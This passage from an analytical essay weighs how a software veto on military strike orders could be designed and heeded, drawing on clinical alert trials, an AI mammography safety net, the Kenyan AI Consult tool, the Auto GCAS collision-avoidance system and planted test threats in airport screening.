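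Clinicians could still get around the hard stop by calling the pharmacy, or by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They gave that reason only seven times.

The clinicians with the hard stop got 194 alerts, and after 57 percent of them they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the other group, 148 orders would have set off the alert, and after 13.5 percent of them the clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

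But the alert also kept four patients from getting drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. According to Penn Medicine, the delays harmed none of the four. The university's ethics board, which had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to half of the clinicians, stopped the trial after six months.

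At the comparison group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders. They dropped 111, so the hard stop changed about 85 decisions, or roughly 21 for each delayed treatment. The delays could be justified if many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, but the researchers had not reviewed the records that might have shown whether they would have.

A stop that allows exceptions can also become less effective over time. In this study, the effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end. The clinicians may have tired of the alert or become better at getting around it.

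A force could use hard stops for planned strikes on buildings and soft stops for air support. A three-day delay would matter little for many fixed military targets, but a three-minute phone call could be too long for soldiers under fire. The force would also need someone with fresh images and the authority to release a strike at any hour. That person would soon have a queue if they had to review all 58 or 59 objections a day, most of them wrong, but reviewing only the 11 that pass a second test looks feasible.

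### A second reader for mammograms

Breast screening closely resembles a strike veto because cancers are rare and software can warn against a decision a professional has already made. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds them suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to call her back for more tests.

The PRAIM study, reported by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in this program. Radiologists could choose to use viewing software with an AI "safety net". They first judged whether the images looked suspicious without the AI's help. If they saw nothing suspicious but the AI rated the images highly suspicious, the software showed an alert marking the area of concern, and the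 radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used the software. The safety net showed an alert for 2,233 of them, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts. Doctors called back 541 of these women and found 204 cancers. So at least 9 percent of the alerts were correct, although only about 0.6 percent of all the women in the study had cancer.

Radiologists accepted 48 percent of the alerts, far more than doctors usually accept from prescribing software. Accepting an alert was a fairly small step because it led to a discussion rather than directly to a biopsy. A veto could work the same way if accepting the machine's objection sent the strike to a second team instead of cancelling it.

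Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were selective, because the study did not establish how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts they rejected had cancer. If 20 did, the radiologists overrode 9 percent of the correct alerts and 57 percent of the false ones, a selectivity of about 6. If 100 did, they overrode 33 percent of the correct alerts and 55 percent of the false ones, a selectivity of only 1.7. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

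After statistical adjustment, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women. The study was not randomized, and some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software. Many of the extra cancers were early-stage ones that might never have caused harm.

The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI viewer only for images the AI considered normal, which they could identify from their work list. They read the rest in their old viewer, where the safety net could not interrupt them. They had practical reasons, such as a zoom function that the new viewer lacked. But commanders could do the same thing for worse reasons by sending routine strikes through the system with the veto and doubtful ones through another. A force would have to ensure that no strike order can reach a weapon without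 going through the check.

The safety net would keep up with the pace of strikes. It interrupted fewer than 1 percent of readings, and the median reading time for those cases was 99 seconds. At 1,000 strikes a day, that rate would produce about nine objections. But the threshold would need frequent adjustment, because conditions can change much faster in a war than in a screening program. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites and had to reset its threshold because the images differed too much from the earlier test data.

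### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult, a more general second reader, checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. It sends the notes from each visit to a language model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o in both studies described here. A green mark means the model found no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up reports a serious problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

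Penda first considered running its software check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable reversing it, so Penda made the software check each part of the notes as soon as the clinician finished it. A commander who has already announced a strike to superiors may be just as reluctant to reverse it, which is a good reason to run the veto check before final approval.

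*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had used the tool, found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid errors before it pointed them out. The share of their visits that set off a red alert at the first check fell from 45 to 35 percent, while the share in the other group stayed at 45 to 50 percent. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

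Michigan Public reports one case from the clinics in which AI Consult seems to have helped. A clinician named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credited the tool's double-checking and said she would have missed the sign on any other day.

A larger test of the benefit to patients was less encouraging. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

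The same trial suggests that people also ignore objections for reasons other than false alarms. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Yet clinicians fully followed only 195, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The experts considered 716 of these responses unjustified, including many in which the clinician had followed at least some of the advice.

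A clinician's own plan could also have been reasonable, so appropriate advice isn't always a correct objection. But if the experts were roughly right, making a veto more accurate won't be enough to make commanders heed it. Penda's visits lasted a median of 11 minutes, so clinicians may not have had time to comply fully. During a fast campaign, commanders could act more easily on an objection that names one fact to check, such as a school on a public map, than on a list of improvements.

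### A system that waits until the last moment

Designers can also limit a system to the few cases where it is almost certainly right. The US Air Force did this with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground.

Earlier ground collision systems only warned the pilot, which didn't help a pilot who had passed out. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, wrote that so many warnings were false that pilots quickly learned to ignore them or turned the systems off. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe a Pentagon analysis from 2005 and 2006 which found that the rate of crashes into the ground had not changed despite numerous warning systems.

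Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Its designers ranked doing no harm to the pilot or aircraft first, not interfering with the mission second, and avoiding a collision third.

Engineers had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up at the limit of their comfort, to learn what they would regard as interference. The engineers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. A pilot who is awake and aware of the danger has nearly always pulled up by then, so most aircraft that get that close to a crash really are in trouble. Waiting therefore raises the base rate of real emergencies among the aircraft the system acts on.

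The Air Force tested the collision avoidance system on 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots, who said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Their trust matters because pilots can switch the system off. Popular Science reports that Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, has credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 F-16s.

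Even these successes can be hard to count. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents. The Air Force Safety Center credited the software in all three, but Lockheed counted only one as a definite save.

A strike veto can copy the narrow scope of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, but not its timing. The danger to an aircraft becomes more obvious as it nears the ground, but waiting until the last second before a strike doesn't make it more obvious that a building listed as a barracks is a school. A narrow veto would have to rely on strong evidence instead, such as a match between the target's coordinates and an entry on a recently verified list of hospitals.

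Suppose such a veto catches only 30 percent of bad orders but objects to 0.05 percent of sound ones. In 10,000 strikes, 100 of them bad, it would raise about 35 objections, and 30 of them would be right. Even in the busiest campaign, that would mean three or four objections a day, and commanders would have time to examine every one. But the other 70 bad strikes would go ahead without an objection, and some people would probably take the lack of an objection as approval.

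The ranking of principles is also harder to defend for strikes. The pilot bears most of the risk if Auto GCAS intervenes too late. If a veto system ranks the mission above preventing bad strikes, civilians bear most of the risk, and they had no say in the ranking. Almost every pilot also wants to avoid the ground, while a commander with an unlawful aim wants the strike to go ahead.

### Planted test orders

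Airport baggage screeners rarely see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals the test and records the result. Screeners therefore see threats more often than passengers carry them, which raises the apparent base rate.

A force could do the same by planting bad orders, with matching objections, among the ones its staff reviews. The chemical plant experiment suggests that this could make people respond to more objections. But in the 10,000-strike example, the force would have to plant 405 objections, on top of the 585 objections to real orders, for half of the total to be correct. Reviewing the planted ones would take almost 68 hours at ten minutes each.

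People might also become more willing to uphold objections without getting any better at judging them. If a staff upheld a random half of all objections instead of a random 15 percent, it would stop about 45 bad strikes instead of 14, but it would also block about 248 sound ones instead of 74.

Planted orders are more promising for measuring selectivity. At a base rate of 1 percent, a force would need about 10,800 real strikes to collect the 97 correct objections required for each period of the fatigue test described earlier. Five planted orders a day would produce those 97 objections in three weeks at any base rate, and the force would know the right answer to each order.

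The planted orders would have to be as hard to judge as real ones, so past mistakes with the names and locations changed would make good material. The system would also need a reliable way to stop a test order from reaching a weapon if someone approves it.

Five tests a day would add less than an hour of work, so testing could continue even during a fast campaign, although it would be wise to exempt requests from troops under fire. A commander who has seen many tests may also dismiss a correct objection as another test, a danger that better software can't remove.

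### Reasons, coaching and later review

Requiring people to respond to an alert doesn't necessarily make them more likely to heed it. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested alerts about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group of clinicians had to respond to the alert, while the other got an ordinary passive one. The required response reduced these prescriptions no more than the passive alert did.

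Penda's first month with AI Consult was similarly disappointing. Clinicians had to acknowledge every red alert, but they still left a serious problem unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits. The rate was about the same for clinicians whose notes the software checked in the background without showing them alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so inaccurate alerts didn't seem to be the cause.

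Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The rate fell to 20 percent, while it stayed at about 40 percent in the group without alerts. Penda also made the software faster and more reliable during the study, so coaching doesn't explain the whole drop. Among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate rose again toward the end of the study.

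Ranking commanders by how rarely they override the machine's vetoes would be a mistake if most of those vetoes are wrong. A commander who judged every veto correctly would override most of them, and so would rank below one who obeyed half at random. Reviewers would have to judge whether each override was right, which requires investigating the strike.

Investigators would still find mistakes far more efficiently by examining overrides than by auditing strikes at random. The selective reviewer described earlier overrides 506 objections, 36 of them correct, so investigators who picked from these overrides at random would find a bad strike in about one of every 14 cases. Among the strikes that the veto passed without objection, they would find one in about 940.

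Writing a reason takes perhaps a minute, and the investigation happens after the strike, so neither would slow a campaign much. The reason is useful mainly because it gives investigators a claim to check. If an officer wrote that a drone had confirmed fighters were there that morning, investigators can look for the footage. Even with a vague reason like "target confirmed", they at least know which officer needs coaching. But investigators have to report their findings within weeks, while the same people are still approving strikes.

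### Limits set beforehand

All of these measures except the strictest hard stops still leave the last decision to a person in a hurry. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that people should instead decide in advance how much risk of harming civilians, and how much risk of missing a real threat, a system may accept. During operations, he argues, they should watch for signs that the whole system is failing rather than second-guess individual decisions.

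Santoro gives the example of a white van that might carry explosives, which soldiers judge by its movements, its timing and its distance from known threats. Santoro argues that designers can build these cues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a person. If the situation is too new for a model, there is little reason to expect a stressed soldier to do better.

The argument is persuasive about the balance between errors. A commander with 30 seconds to decide is poorly placed to judge how many sound strikes are worth losing to save a school, and different commanders would give different answers. The argument also holds for failures that affect many strikes at once. If misaligned satellite images set off a hundred objections in an hour, someone who monitors the whole system can halt the batch, whereas a lawyer who reviews objections one at a time may take much longer to see the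 pattern.

Santoro's argument is less persuasive about individual objections. It rejects last-minute overrides by people under extreme time pressure who know no more than the system. But reviewers sometimes have more time and know more, as did the students who could look at a heat image. The building in Minab had stood there for years, so a reviewer could have called for a new image. The Pennsylvania trial also shows what can go wrong when designers fix a rule beforehand and make exceptions difficult.

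A force could combine the two approaches, choosing between them based on the time available. For planned strikes, a person with new evidence could override an objection. When there is no time to gather new evidence, the limits set beforehand would apply, including a more permissive limit for troops under fire. Commanders would then have an incentive to exaggerate urgency, so investigators would need to review claims of urgency as well as overrides.

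Setting limits in advance also gives much power to whoever sets them. If the same command can raise the veto's threshold just before a campaign, it doesn't need to override anything. A threshold change deserves at least as much outside scrutiny as Arkin and colleagues wanted for overrides of their governor, because it can let through hundreds of bad strikes without producing any objections to review.
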